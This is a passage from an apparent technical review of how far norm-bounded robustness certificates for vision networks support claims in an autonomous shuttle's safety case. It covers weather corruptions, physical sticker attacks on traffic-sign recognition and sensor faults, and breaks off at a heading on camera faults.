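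They also doubt that a developer should accept worse performance on ordinary signs in return for robustness to tiny changes. Certified training still requires this trade-off, as the CIFAR-10 results in the previous section show. Mangal and colleagues reply that the trade-off is not fundamental, because a theorem guarantees that an accurate, robust and easily certified function exists if images of different classes are far enough apart. They acknowledge, though, that training may not find it.

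Gilmer and colleagues direct their criticism at papers that claim to improve security. That criticism does not settle whether robustness to small perturbations is useful evidence about accidents.

### Is robustness a minimal requirement?

Mangal and colleagues concede that the attacker in the definition is unrealistic, because real attackers do not have to stay inside a norm ball and rarely control every pixel. They argue that robustness in the ball is a starting point for stronger forms of robustness. If a network cannot withstand changes of 4 brightness levels, it seems unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom.

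This argument is decisive only if every realistic attacker can do everything that the bounded attacker can. An attacker with a sticker can make large changes to a small part of the image but none to the rest. A network might fail under a coordinated change to three million pixel values and still correctly read every sign with a sticker on it. Robustness in the norm ball is therefore strictly necessary only against attackers who can produce any perturbation in the ball, and whether it matters against other attackers is an empirical question. Mangal and colleagues themselves observe that companies deploy networks that are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that few have adopted certified defences.

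One argument for norm bounds is that they make a robustness claim precise enough to prove, although a norm is a crude measure of whether two images look alike. Ideally, a network's output would stay the same whenever two images look the same to a person, but nobody can write that condition down formally. A second network could judge whether the images look alike, but an attacker could fool both networks at once.

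They also argue from the reasons for a network's answers, using the example of a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Adversarial examples are evidence of a similar defect, because a meaningless pattern changes the answer. Robustness is therefore necessary for what they call conceptual soundness (using features that a person would accept as reasons). It is not sufficient, because removing the tennis ball would take a large change to the image, so this classifier could be robust to every small perturbation.

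Mangal and colleagues also infer that more robust vision networks could make the whole system safer. They draw on earlier studies in which more accurate networks led to stronger formal safety guarantees, and networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust. The second finding doesn't show that more robustness would make the system safer, because it compares different inputs to the same network rather than different networks. Making a network more robust could still lower its overall accuracy. The finding does suggest using a robustness check to decide which outputs to trust.

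Some researchers also cite wider benefits of norm-bounded robustness, including better performance on unfamiliar data. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under adversarial changes and errors under random noise have the same underlying cause. If a network's robustness carries over to noise or weather, a developer can measure that directly, and the measurement would be better evidence than the norm-bounded result.

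### What users read into a certificate

In *Position*, Andrew Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics of certification but worry about how people interpret it. They point out that a certificate gives a distance within which the label won't change. This isn't the same as the distance to the nearest attack, because the image may already have been attacked and the certificate may be for the wrong label.

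The two-pixel network from the previous section shows how this happens. The original image is (16, 12), its score s is 9, and the network is robust at radius 4. Suppose an attacker darkens the second pixel by 10, giving (16, 2), without changing the correct label. Now s = −11, so the network gives the wrong label. In the ball of radius 4 around this new image, the second pixel is at most 6 and s is at most −3. A verifier would therefore correctly certify the attacked image at radius 4.

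A theorem by Mangal and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it assumes that the attacker moved the image by no more than the certified radius. Under that assumption, an input that passes a certifier's check during operation is not an adversarial example, because the original image lies inside the certified ball around the attacked one and so has the same label. An attacker who moves the second pixel by 5, to (16, 7), changes the label, but the check at radius 4 fails because (16, 8) has a positive score. The attacker who moved it by 10 passes the check because that change broke the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that the attack did not change the label, and the network may have been wrong about the original image too.

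Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information for a user. This is a fair warning about certificates for live camera frames, but it goes too far for a developer with labelled test images, who knows the correct answers.

Cullen and colleagues also caution that a certificate in one norm may mean little in another, as the conversion from an L2 radius to brightness levels in the previous section showed. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so they recommend limiting who can see the certificates. They worry most about "security theater", in which a company that has "guaranteed" robustness neglects its other defences.

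They agree that a partial guarantee is better than none, but think that talk of guarantees makes complacency likely. A safety case is a reasonable remedy because it requires the developer to write down exactly what the certificate is supposed to support. The rest of this section does so for five claims, from weakest to strongest.

### "The output is stable near this test image"

A verifier proves almost exactly this. To turn the proof into a claim about the shuttle's software, the developer needs to show that the verifier is correct, that the vehicle runs the verified network with the same preprocessing, and that rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. To claim that the output is also correct, the developer needs to show that the true label stays the same throughout the ball and that the output matches it.

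The remaining defeaters mostly concern software. For example, the vehicle may load the wrong weights. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder on the source code of the object detector YOLO and found unchecked memory operations that could lead to incorrect but plausible weights. No robustness proof would reveal such an error, because the verifier works on the intended weights.

With those premises in place, the claim is very secure. Its weakness is that the shuttle will probably never see that image again.

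### "Small sensor noise does not change the output"

This claim needs measurements that relate the noise to the ball. Some disturbances fit an L∞ ball exactly. When a camera rounds brightness to whole numbers, each value moves by at most half a level, so a proof at a radius of 0.5 levels covers every rounding error. Similarly, if a supplier replaces the colour-conversion software and engineers establish that no value can change by more than one level, a proof at a radius of 1 level for a given image shows that the new software doesn't change the output on that image. The proof also covers any later version that stays within the same limit.

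That answers the objection that the regions are always arbitrary, and it gives Khlaaf and Ryan a small claim that a robustness proof supports.

Random camera noise fits a norm ball less well because it has no strict upper limit. Suppose the noise in each value is independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels. About 95% of the values then stay within an L∞ radius of 4. But a one-megapixel colour image has three million values, so about 136,000 of them move by more than 4 in a typical frame, and practically every noisy frame is outside the ball. A radius of 12 would contain about 99.4% of frames. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise has an L2 norm of about 13.6, compared with a radius of 0.5 for the large-image certificates described in the previous section.

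A claim about random noise is much easier to test directly. If the network gives the right output on 3,000 noisy copies of an image, the developer can say with 95% confidence that such noise causes an error on that image less than once in 1,000 times. The noise model has to be realistic, but so does the radius in a proof.

Noise tests and worst-case tests can give very different results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the network that openpilot, a driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. They altered the part of each video frame that showed that vehicle. When it was within 20 m, random noise caused an average error of 0.30 m, while an optimised attack caused one of 34.45 m. Passing the noise test was therefore no evidence of worst-case robustness,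 and the attack result does not show that ordinary camera noise would cause a crash.

### "The network has no gross instability on the test set"

Here the developer combines many local results. The developer has to define "gross", for example as a change of output when no pixel changes by more than one brightness level, and report the images on which the verifier timed out, because they are neither passes nor failures.

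A certified rate averaged over a whole test set can hide a much lower rate on the images that matter most for safety. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 400 show pedestrians at dusk. If the verifier certifies 100 of the dusk images and 9,100 of the others, the overall rate is 92%, but the rate for dusk is 25%. A safety case should report both figures and whether the pedestrians in the uncertified images were close to the vehicle.

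Certified accuracy is useful for comparing versions of a network. A sharp drop after retraining or quantisation would be a good reason to delay the release, even if ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The developer would still have to investigate the cause, since the new network might be less stable or just harder for the verifier to bound.

### Passed and failed tests

A counterexample or a sound proof settles whether a network is locally robust at one image. An unsuccessful attack leaves the question open and can be misleading. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found to be less robust than first reported.

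One warning sign is that a network appears to withstand a stronger attack better than a weaker one, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. The stop-sign tests by Chen and colleagues may contain an example. A YOLO detector found 63% of the signs under random noise and 61% under a one-step gradient attack, but 89% under a many-step attack. With the same limits on the change, the many-step attack should do at least as much damage as the one-step attack, so either the limits differed or the many-step attack failed to find the errors. An assessor who saw only the 89% would think the detector much more robust than it was.

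A failed test is less informative about safety than about robustness. Most networks with ordinary training, including those that perform well in normal use, have counterexamples at the usual radii. Suppose 95 out of 100 good detectors and 98 out of 100 dangerous ones have a counterexample. On the measure of evidential support from the first section, a failed test then supports the claim that the detector is dangerous by only 0.03/1.93, or about 0.02.

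Which claims a counterexample undermines depends most on how it could arise. If random noise at the camera's measured level makes the detector miss a pedestrian, that is direct evidence against the claim that the detector works in the street. If the failure requires a precise change to every pixel, it mainly defeats claims that the detector can withstand attackers. In both cases the engineers get an image they can study and use in training.

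A pass is rarer and could in principle be more informative. But networks with high certified accuracy usually get it from certified training, which often lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Without the ordinary test results, an assessor can't tell whether a network that passes is a better or worse detector.

### "An attacker limited to the ball cannot succeed"

Mangal and colleagues show that a network's accuracy against such an attacker is at least its certified accuracy on the distribution of unaltered images, provided the attack doesn't change the true label. Suppose the attacker changes an image drawn at random from that distribution by at most ε. If the network was correct and certified on the original image, its prediction stays the same, so it is still correct.

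The theorem assumes the separation between classes described in the first section, which ensures that the true label cannot change inside the ball. To apply it, the developer also has to estimate certified accuracy from a test set. For the CIFAR-10 network with 66.0% certified accuracy on 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, limits the estimation error to 1.9 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. The accuracy under attack is therefore at least 64.1% at that confidence level, provided that the test images are a random sample from the distribution.

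That guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't show that an attack cannot succeed, since an attacker could still succeed on more than a third of images. It is also an average over randomly drawn images, whereas Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to choose the stop sign. A sensible attacker would choose the junction where the network is weakest.

The developer can aim for a stronger claim by running a certifier on every camera frame and not relying on frames that fail the check. The certifier has to be fast enough for the vehicle, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can deliberately make the check fail. If the shuttle stops whenever a frame fails, the attacker can stop it at will.

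The safety case must also give a reason to believe that the attacker is limited to changes within the norm ball. An attacker would probably need access to the data between the camera and the network to make a separate small change to every pixel. With that access, the attacker could replace the whole frame with a picture of an empty road. Securing the data connection would prevent both attacks, while a robustness certificate covers only the small changes, which such an attacker has little reason to choose.

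### Stickers, patches and projected light

Physical attackers change the object in front of the camera. Suppose a stop sign fills 40 by 40 pixels of the image, and a white sticker covers a tenth of it. If the sticker raises the green and blue values of those 160 pixels by 200 levels, the change has an L∞ size of 200, while the usual limits are 8 or less. Its L2 size, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, is about 14. Even a weak projector that brightens the whole sign by 30 levels makes a change of 30 in L∞ and about 8 in L2. The certificates from the previous section, with L2 radii of 0.5 to 1.9, are far too small to cover either case.

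A proof about stickers would need a different region, defined by where a sticker can be and how large it is.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions, and claimed this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

In later tests on more cars, the attacks succeeded less often. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands in the US. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide stop signs or speed-limit signs, and designed the stickers on publicly available networks because the cars' own networks are secret. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network, with three runs each. In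 28 combinations the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car, it missed the sign every time. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were transferred to other networks.

Three runs are too few to rule out an effective attack, since one that works 63% of the time would still fail in all three about 1 time in 20. The team also drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The results show that the published attacks don't work reliably on every car, but not that a particular car is safe from them.

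Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is one reason for the low success rate. In a separate experiment, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory a minute later, and cleared it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. With five such moments and an independent 50% chance at each, the attack succeeds only about 3% of the time.

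This explanation is plausible, but the results from the four cars don't fully fit it. The car without this memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that missed the stop signs had the memory. Other differences between the cars must matter too.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. If the attacker has a 50% chance at each of five moments, the attack succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied their formula for the effect of memory to measurements from research networks, and estimated that one published method would hide a stop sign in 12.4% of cases but produce a false one in 64.2%. The two attacks would look much more alike if one counted only the frames on which the network was wrong.

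Whether an attack succeeds or fails on a network is a poor guide to whether it will succeed on a vehicle. To support a claim that the shuttle resists stickers, a safety case needs physical tests of the whole system, including tests with false signs as well as hidden ones. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the networks in the four cars are robust in any norm, so we can't use the cars' resistance to stickers to judge the value of norm-bounded certificates.

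### "The detector is reliable in its domain"

This is the claim the shuttle's safety case needs, and it requires the most additional premises, none of which a robustness proof provides. The test images must represent the streets, weather and light in the operational design domain, and the detector must be accurate enough on them. The developer also needs a way to use results on individual frames to estimate the risk of missing a pedestrian for long enough to cause a crash.

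A robustness result can extend each correct test result from one image to a ball of images, but that ball covers little of what happens on the street. At 40 km/h and 30 frames per second, the shuttle moves 37 cm between consecutive camera frames. If the edge of a dark coat against a bright wall shifts by a single pixel between those frames, some pixel values change by 100 levels or more. A ball with a radius of 4 levels around the first frame then does not contain the next frame of the same pedestrian.

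The developer could still argue that stability around many test images makes failures on new images less likely. That argument would need evidence about how often future inputs fall in or near the verified regions, and how the network behaves between those regions. The developer would also have to cover rain, glare and a replacement camera separately, because they can change an image by far more than the verified radius.

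Khlaaf and Ryan have the stronger argument about the claim that the shuttle's detector is reliable. Removing the robustness proof from the safety case would weaken this claim very little. The proof also could not replace the ordinary test results, because it does not show that the detector's outputs are right.

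## Does norm-bounded robustness carry over to weather, light and new places?

Rain, dusk and unfamiliar streets change a camera image by far more than the usual norm limits, so a certificate for a stored image does not cover them. Training a network to withstand small worst-case changes could still help it cope with other kinds of change, such as bad weather. In experiments since 2019, such training has helped with noise and many kinds of blur but has often worsened performance in fog and at low contrast.

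### How far ordinary changes move an image

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 values. Brightening every value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 changes the image by 0.1 in L∞ and by 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8, in L2. A person would see a slightly brighter photograph, but the change is three to six times the usual L∞ limits of 8/255 and 4/255, and nearly 40 times the usual L2 limit of about 1. The smoothing certificate with a radius of 1.16 covers a uniform brightening of only three-quarters of one level on the 0–255 scale.

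L2 distances also grow with resolution, because they combine the changes to every value in the image. The same brightening of a one-megapixel image has an L2 size of 173. An L2 radius that seems large for a small image can therefore be negligible for an image from a real camera.

Here are rough sizes for some other changes:

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limits in robustness studies | 0.016 to 0.031 | 0.5 to 1 |
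| Random camera noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels | about 0.04 | 3 |
| A raindrop on the lens changes 20 × 20 pixels by 0.3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| A lamp post as tall as the image moves sideways by one pixel | 0.39 | 14 |
| Every value gets brighter by 0.1 | 0.1 | 39 |
| Fog changes the values by 0.2 (root mean square) | at least 0.2 | 78 |

The lamp post in the table differs from its background by 100 levels, and nothing else in the image moves. If the whole image slides by one pixel, the distance is larger because every edge contributes to it.

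A standard formula describes what fog does. If a surface at distance d has brightness x in clear air, its brightness in fog is

x′ = t·x + (1 − t)·A, where t = e^(−βd).

A is the brightness of the fog, and β is larger for denser fog. When the visibility is 200 m, β is about 0.015 per metre. A dark coat with brightness 0.1, seen from 50 m through fog with brightness 0.8, then appears at 0.47, a change of 94 levels. Even at 10 m the coat changes by 25 levels, three times the larger of the usual limits. The fog also weakens contrast. At 50 m, the difference between the coat and a wall just behind it shrinks to 47% of what it was.

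If an image lies outside the ball, that means only that the proof does not apply to it. The network may well read it correctly. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, tested a network for German traffic signs under several kinds of change. Simulated haze and fog hardly reduced its confidence in the right answer on any image. The network did worse under simulated snow, and also under a one-step gradient attack, which makes only a small change to every pixel. The size of a change in a norm was no guide to whether it would harm this network. (It is a single network, and the result depends on how dense the team made the fog.)

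### Why a larger radius does not help

Developers can't solve the problem by proving robustness at a larger radius, even with a much faster verifier. The smallest L2 ball that contains the brightened image has a radius of 38.8. Suppose that the original image shows a pedestrian who fills 20 × 50 pixels, or 3,000 values, in front of a wall. If the pedestrian and the wall differ by 0.3 in each value, painting over the pedestrian with more wall moves the image by 0.3 × √3,000, or about 16. Even a difference of 0.7 would move it by only 38.3. The ball therefore contains a picture of the same street without the pedestrian, and a network that is robust across the whole ball would have to give the same output for both pictures.

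A correct detector must give different outputs for these two pictures, so it cannot be robust at this radius. A proof that a detector reports the pedestrian throughout the ball would also prove that it reports pedestrians who aren't there.

The L∞ norm has the same problem. At dusk, a coat might have a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 80. A ball large enough to contain the brightened image lets each pixel change by 25 levels, and brightening the coat by 20 and darkening the wall by 20 makes them identical. In a very dark scene, this can happen within the usual limits. If the coat is at 12 and the wall at 24, changing each by 6 levels is enough to hide the pedestrian, and a radius of 8/255 permits that.

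Zhao and colleagues assume that the correct answer never changes inside the ball, based on a finding that images from different classes lie far apart. Mangal and colleagues need a similar separation for their theorem that accuracy and robustness are compatible. But the finding came from image datasets, not from continuous video recorded by a vehicle. Two frames from the shuttle's camera, taken just before and just after a small, distant pedestrian steps out from behind a van, can be much closer together than a photograph of a dog and one of a cat. A developer who relies on the assumption should check it on the shuttle's own night images.

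The norm ball usually used around a photograph excludes a slightly brighter version of it but includes many images with faint patterns that no weather could produce. A region containing only the brightened or foggy versions of the photograph would avoid both problems but would not be a norm ball.

### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Norm-bounded proofs don't cover changes in weather, so any benefit there depends on how robust networks behave outside the ball, which researchers can only learn by experiment. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of synthetic corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, several kinds of blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital changes such as low contrast and JPEG compression. A companion set, CIFAR-10-C, applies the same kinds of corruption to the small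 CIFAR-10 images.

Most of the robust networks in these experiments come from adversarial training, in which an attack such as PGD alters each training image within the norm ball and the network learns from the altered images. This doesn't prove that the network is robust, but it usually reduces accuracy less than certified training does.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) examines why adversarial training had uneven effects on CIFAR-10-C. The training improved accuracy under every type of noise and many types of blur, but lowered it under fog and low contrast. The most severe contrast setting makes a large but ordinary change to the image. At that setting, a network with standard training classified 85.66% of images correctly, even though it was easier to fool within the norm ball, and one with adversarial training classified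 only 55.29%.

Their explanation treats an image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies are broad changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine texture and grain. Natural images contain mostly low frequencies, while random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of the noise is fine grain. A network that learns to ignore fine grain is less disturbed by noise but depends more on broad patterns.

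Low contrast weakens exactly those broad patterns. To lower the contrast, one multiplies each value's distance from the mean brightness m by a factor c below 1. The change to the image is then

x′ − x = −(1 − c)(x − m),

which is a faint negative of the picture itself and so consists mostly of low frequencies. Fog does something similar by pulling every surface towards the brightness of the fog.

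Yin and colleagues tested this by adding waves of the same L2 size, one at a time, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest. With random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one. The noise had the same L2 size for both networks, so no one could have predicted from its size alone which would do better.

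Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest simulated fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest. Fog has a structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks. In later experiments on ImageNet-C, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) used a training penalty to control which frequencies a network responds to. A network that relied on low frequencies was the most robust to blur, but robustness to simulated weather seemed to require sensitivity to a broad range of frequencies.

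These results fit the argument by Gilmer et al. that errors under noise and errors under attack have a common cause, but they also suggest that the argument doesn't extend to all corruptions. If the shuttle's developer chose between two detectors by robust accuracy, they could therefore pick the one that is worse in fog. Yin and colleagues had more success with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of transformations to the training images and doesn't use a norm ball. It improved accuracy on nearly all of the corruptions.

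### New photographs and neighbouring video frames

A new place is a different kind of change, because a photograph of a street in another town isn't an altered version of any stored image. The photograph will almost certainly lie outside every ball the developer has verified.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied changes of this kind by testing 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One test set, ImageNetV2, contained new photographs that other researchers had collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. Another, ObjectNet, showed familiar objects in varied scenes. They also included synthetic corruptions and norm-bounded attacks for comparison.

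To separate robustness from general quality, they predicted how accurate an ordinary network would be on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard test set. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network beats that prediction:

ρ = (accuracy on the new photographs) − (accuracy predicted from the standard test set).

The prediction worked very well for ordinary networks. Most methods for making networks robust to synthetic changes, including norm-bounded ones, did little better on the new photographs than the prediction for an ordinary network of the same accuracy. Only training on a larger and more diverse set of images helped on several natural shifts, and it still fell far short of closing the gap.

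Norm-bounded robustness did help with video. Taori and colleagues took single frames from videos and checked whether each network made a mistake on any neighbouring frame, up to ten on either side. People see almost no difference between such frames. Networks with norm-bounded robustness had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. This is evidence that stability inside the ball can extend to small natural changes outside it.

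However, the same kind of training made the networks less accurate to begin with. Although robust networks lost less accuracy between easy and hard frames, they were still less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary network of the same design (ResNet-50), by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 points on the second.

A safety case should give more weight to a network's accuracy on a new test set than to the drop in accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They reasonably call the first more robust, but if the new test set represents the street, the second makes fewer mistakes there.

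### Does the robustness itself survive bad weather?

A developer who claims that the detector withstands a bounded attacker also needs to know whether it still does in the rain. The guarantee that Mangal and colleagues derive from certified accuracy holds only for images from the same distribution as the test set, so a guarantee based on tests in dry weather does not cover attacks in rain or fog.

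Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured this for 706 networks. They took 187 from published work, including the *RobustBench* leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), and trained the rest. They replaced the test images with corrupted ones or with similar photographs from other sources, then attacked those images within the usual radius (8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet).

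Average robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks, by 20 for those trained against L2 attacks, and by 27 for ImageNet networks. The drop varied widely between conditions. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against L∞ attacks, fog lowered robust accuracy by 30 points and low contrast by 32. Gaussian noise lowered it by only 9 points on average, but by 46 for one published training method. All these figures come from attacks, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

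For most conditions, robust accuracy on the changed images rose almost linearly with robust accuracy on ordinary ones. On ImageNet in fog, however, the slope was only about 0.1, so a 10-point gain on ordinary images would mean a gain of about 1 point in fog. Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical network with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images, and predicted that it would reach about 66% on changed CIFAR-10 images under L∞ attacks and 43% on changed ImageNet images. The best network in their CIFAR-10 table reached only 70.7% robust accuracy on ordinary images, so this is a long extrapolation and the exact limits deserve little weight.

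Their results also show that a network can handle corruptions well without any norm-bounded robustness. PLAT and CARD-Deck are two training methods that aim at corruptions rather than attacks, and both were near the top of the RobustBench ranking for corruptions. Here they are beside two networks with adversarial training, all on CIFAR-10 and with L∞ attacks at 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy on changed images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on changed images |
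|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| PLAT, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck, WideResNet-18-2 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two ResNet-18 networks, which have the same design. PLAT's network has almost no robust accuracy, yet it is nearly 16 points more accurate on the changed images. An assessor who rejected it because attacks fool it would reject the one that handles bad weather better. Newer adversarial training with a very large network, the WideResNet-70-16, has recovered much of the lost accuracy but still trails both methods designed for corruptions.

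Adversarial training does help a developer predict performance under noise. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images explained about 80% of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among adversarially trained networks, but almost none of it among ordinary networks. The relationship was weaker for fog and changes in contrast.

Li and colleagues also tried attacks that aren't confined to a norm ball. Networks that did well against norm-bounded attacks also tended to do well against an attack that shifts an image's colours. They found no such relation for an attack that slightly warps the image, which moves edges instead of changing pixel values in place. This is consistent with the geometry, since moving a lamp post by one pixel is a large change in L∞ and a small colour shift is not.

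### Networks that segment scenes and detect objects

Almost all the evidence so far comes from classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, but the shuttle needs bounding boxes and segmentation maps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors under attacks and corruptions, and scores each network by its worst result across all corruptions at medium severity.

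L∞ attacks with the common limit of 8/255 made almost every segmentation network fail completely, which left no differences to compare with performance under corruptions. Segmentation networks that did better under L2 attacks also tended to do better under corruptions, but the relation was not strong. For object detectors, resistance to attacks was unrelated to resistance to corruptions. Ordinary accuracy predicted a detector's performance under corruptions much better.

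The result for detectors is limited evidence because most of them failed almost completely on a few corruptions, such as motion blur and one type of simulated fog, which left their worst-case scores close to zero. Most of the networks in the study also had ordinary training. The comparison shows that small differences in robustness among ordinary detectors are a poor guide to performance in bad weather, but it does not show how a detector trained to be robust would perform.

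Both segmentation networks and detectors were more robust to corruptions when they used a transformer to extract features from the image. But transformers are hard to verify, and those that the 2026 verification competition tested on pixel changes were tiny. A developer who insists on a proof may therefore have to give up the design that works better in bad weather.

All of these experiments used cameras. For lidar, the mismatch between weather and the norm is clear without an experiment. Droplets of fog or rain reflect some of the laser light, which adds false points close to the sensor. They also weaken the pulses, so dark or distant surfaces can vanish from the scan. A certificate that lets every point move by a few centimetres covers neither effect, because it assumes that the number of points stays the same. A certificate for a limited number of added and deleted points would fit better,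 provided the limit came from measurements in real fog. If the shuttle combines a camera with lidar, fog disturbs both at once, and separate certificates for small changes to each would not cover that.

### Synthetic and real weather

Most of the fog and snow in these experiments is computer-generated. Researchers can add it to any labelled image, whereas for real bad weather they have to wait for it, drive through it and label the results. The question for a safety case is whether a network's score in synthetic fog helps predict its performance in real fog.

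Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with driving scenes. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and applied the 15 usual corruptions to its validation images at the middle severity. They then ran the same networks on ACDC, a dataset of real streets in fog, rain and snow and at night, and calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed:

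| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real bad weather and that researchers need not photograph it. They qualify this for individual conditions, and the qualification matters more than the average for a safety case. A claim about the shuttle in fog needs evidence about fog, and results in synthetic fog explained only 12% of the differences between networks in real fog.

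The result for fog is probably poor because the synthetic version works on a flat image without information about distance. By the formula above, in real fog with a visibility of 200 m, a pedestrian at 10 m keeps 86% of the contrast with the background and one at 100 m keeps 22%. An overlay that ignores distance can therefore be too harsh on near pedestrians and too lenient on far ones. The result for night is even less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images brighter and adds no headlights, street lamps or deep shadows.

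Oddly, synthetic frost predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that synthetic frost and real fog may look moderately similar to a network, since the frost corruption lays a translucent picture of frost over the image. It's also possible that some corruptions separate good networks from bad ones whatever the weather. If so, that might partly explain the high correlation for snow too, especially as the synthetic snow doesn't look much like the real snow to a person. A developer should be wary of treating that correlation as proof that the simulation is realistic.

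Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real scores would leave the size of the gap between them unknown. Suppose three networks score 60, 50 and 40 in synthetic snow and 30, 20 and 10 in real snow. The correlation is 1, but the synthetic test overstates every score by 30 points. Agnihotri and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to relative comparisons. Synthetic weather can help a developer find a weakness early or decide which of two detectors to develop further, but it can't supply the miss rate for the safety case.

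The severity levels raise a similar problem, because "severity 3" does not correspond to a visibility in metres or a rainfall in millimetres per hour. The team used this middle level because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong for a useful comparison, which makes sense for ranking networks. But if the shuttle's operational design domain allows fog down to a visibility of 200 m, somebody has to use real images with measured visibility to establish which simulation setting matches it.

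The shuttle from the first section operates by day and night, in rain but not in snow. The synthetic images predicted snow best and night worst, and none of the 15 corruptions is rain. A developer who wants to claim that the detector finds pedestrians on wet streets at night will need real photographs of those conditions.

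## Which sensor and hardware faults do the measurements omit?

Norm-bounded measurements start with images from a working camera and run the network on fault-free hardware. In a vehicle, lenses crack, camera mountings work loose and bits flip in memory. Many of these faults change the input by far more than the usual norm limits. Limits on input changes also don't cover good images that arrive too late or errors inside the network.

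In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, lidar and radar faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They count hardware, calibration and software faults as faults in the strict sense of ISO 26262, and assign environmental ones to ISO 21448. They note that public driving datasets for difficult conditions mostly cover weather, so developers have much less data on faults inside the sensor.

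The table lists faults in order along the signal path, from the lens to the network. The camera rows assume a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, for which the usual perturbation limits are about 0.03 in L∞ and 1 in L2.

| Stage | Example of a fault | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Mud changes 20 × 20 pixels by 0.5 | L∞ 0.5, L2 17 |
| Image sensor | One pixel goes from white to black | L∞ 1, L2 1.73 |
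| Image sensor | Banding darkens every tenth row by 0.05 | L∞ 0.05, L2 6 |
| Image processing | Wrong white balance raises every red value by 0.1 | L∞ 0.1, L2 22 |
| Image processing | Heavy compression changes values by 3 levels (root mean square) | L∞ at least 0.012, L2 4.6 |
| Mounting | The camera turns by 1° | The whole picture slides by about 5 pixels |
| Lidar | One of 32 beams fails | About 3% of the points vanish |
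| Lidar | The scanner turns by 1° | A point 50 m away moves by 87 cm |
| Timing | The camera repeats an old frame | None, since the old frame was a correct image |
| Processor | A bit flips in one of the weights | None |

### Camera faults

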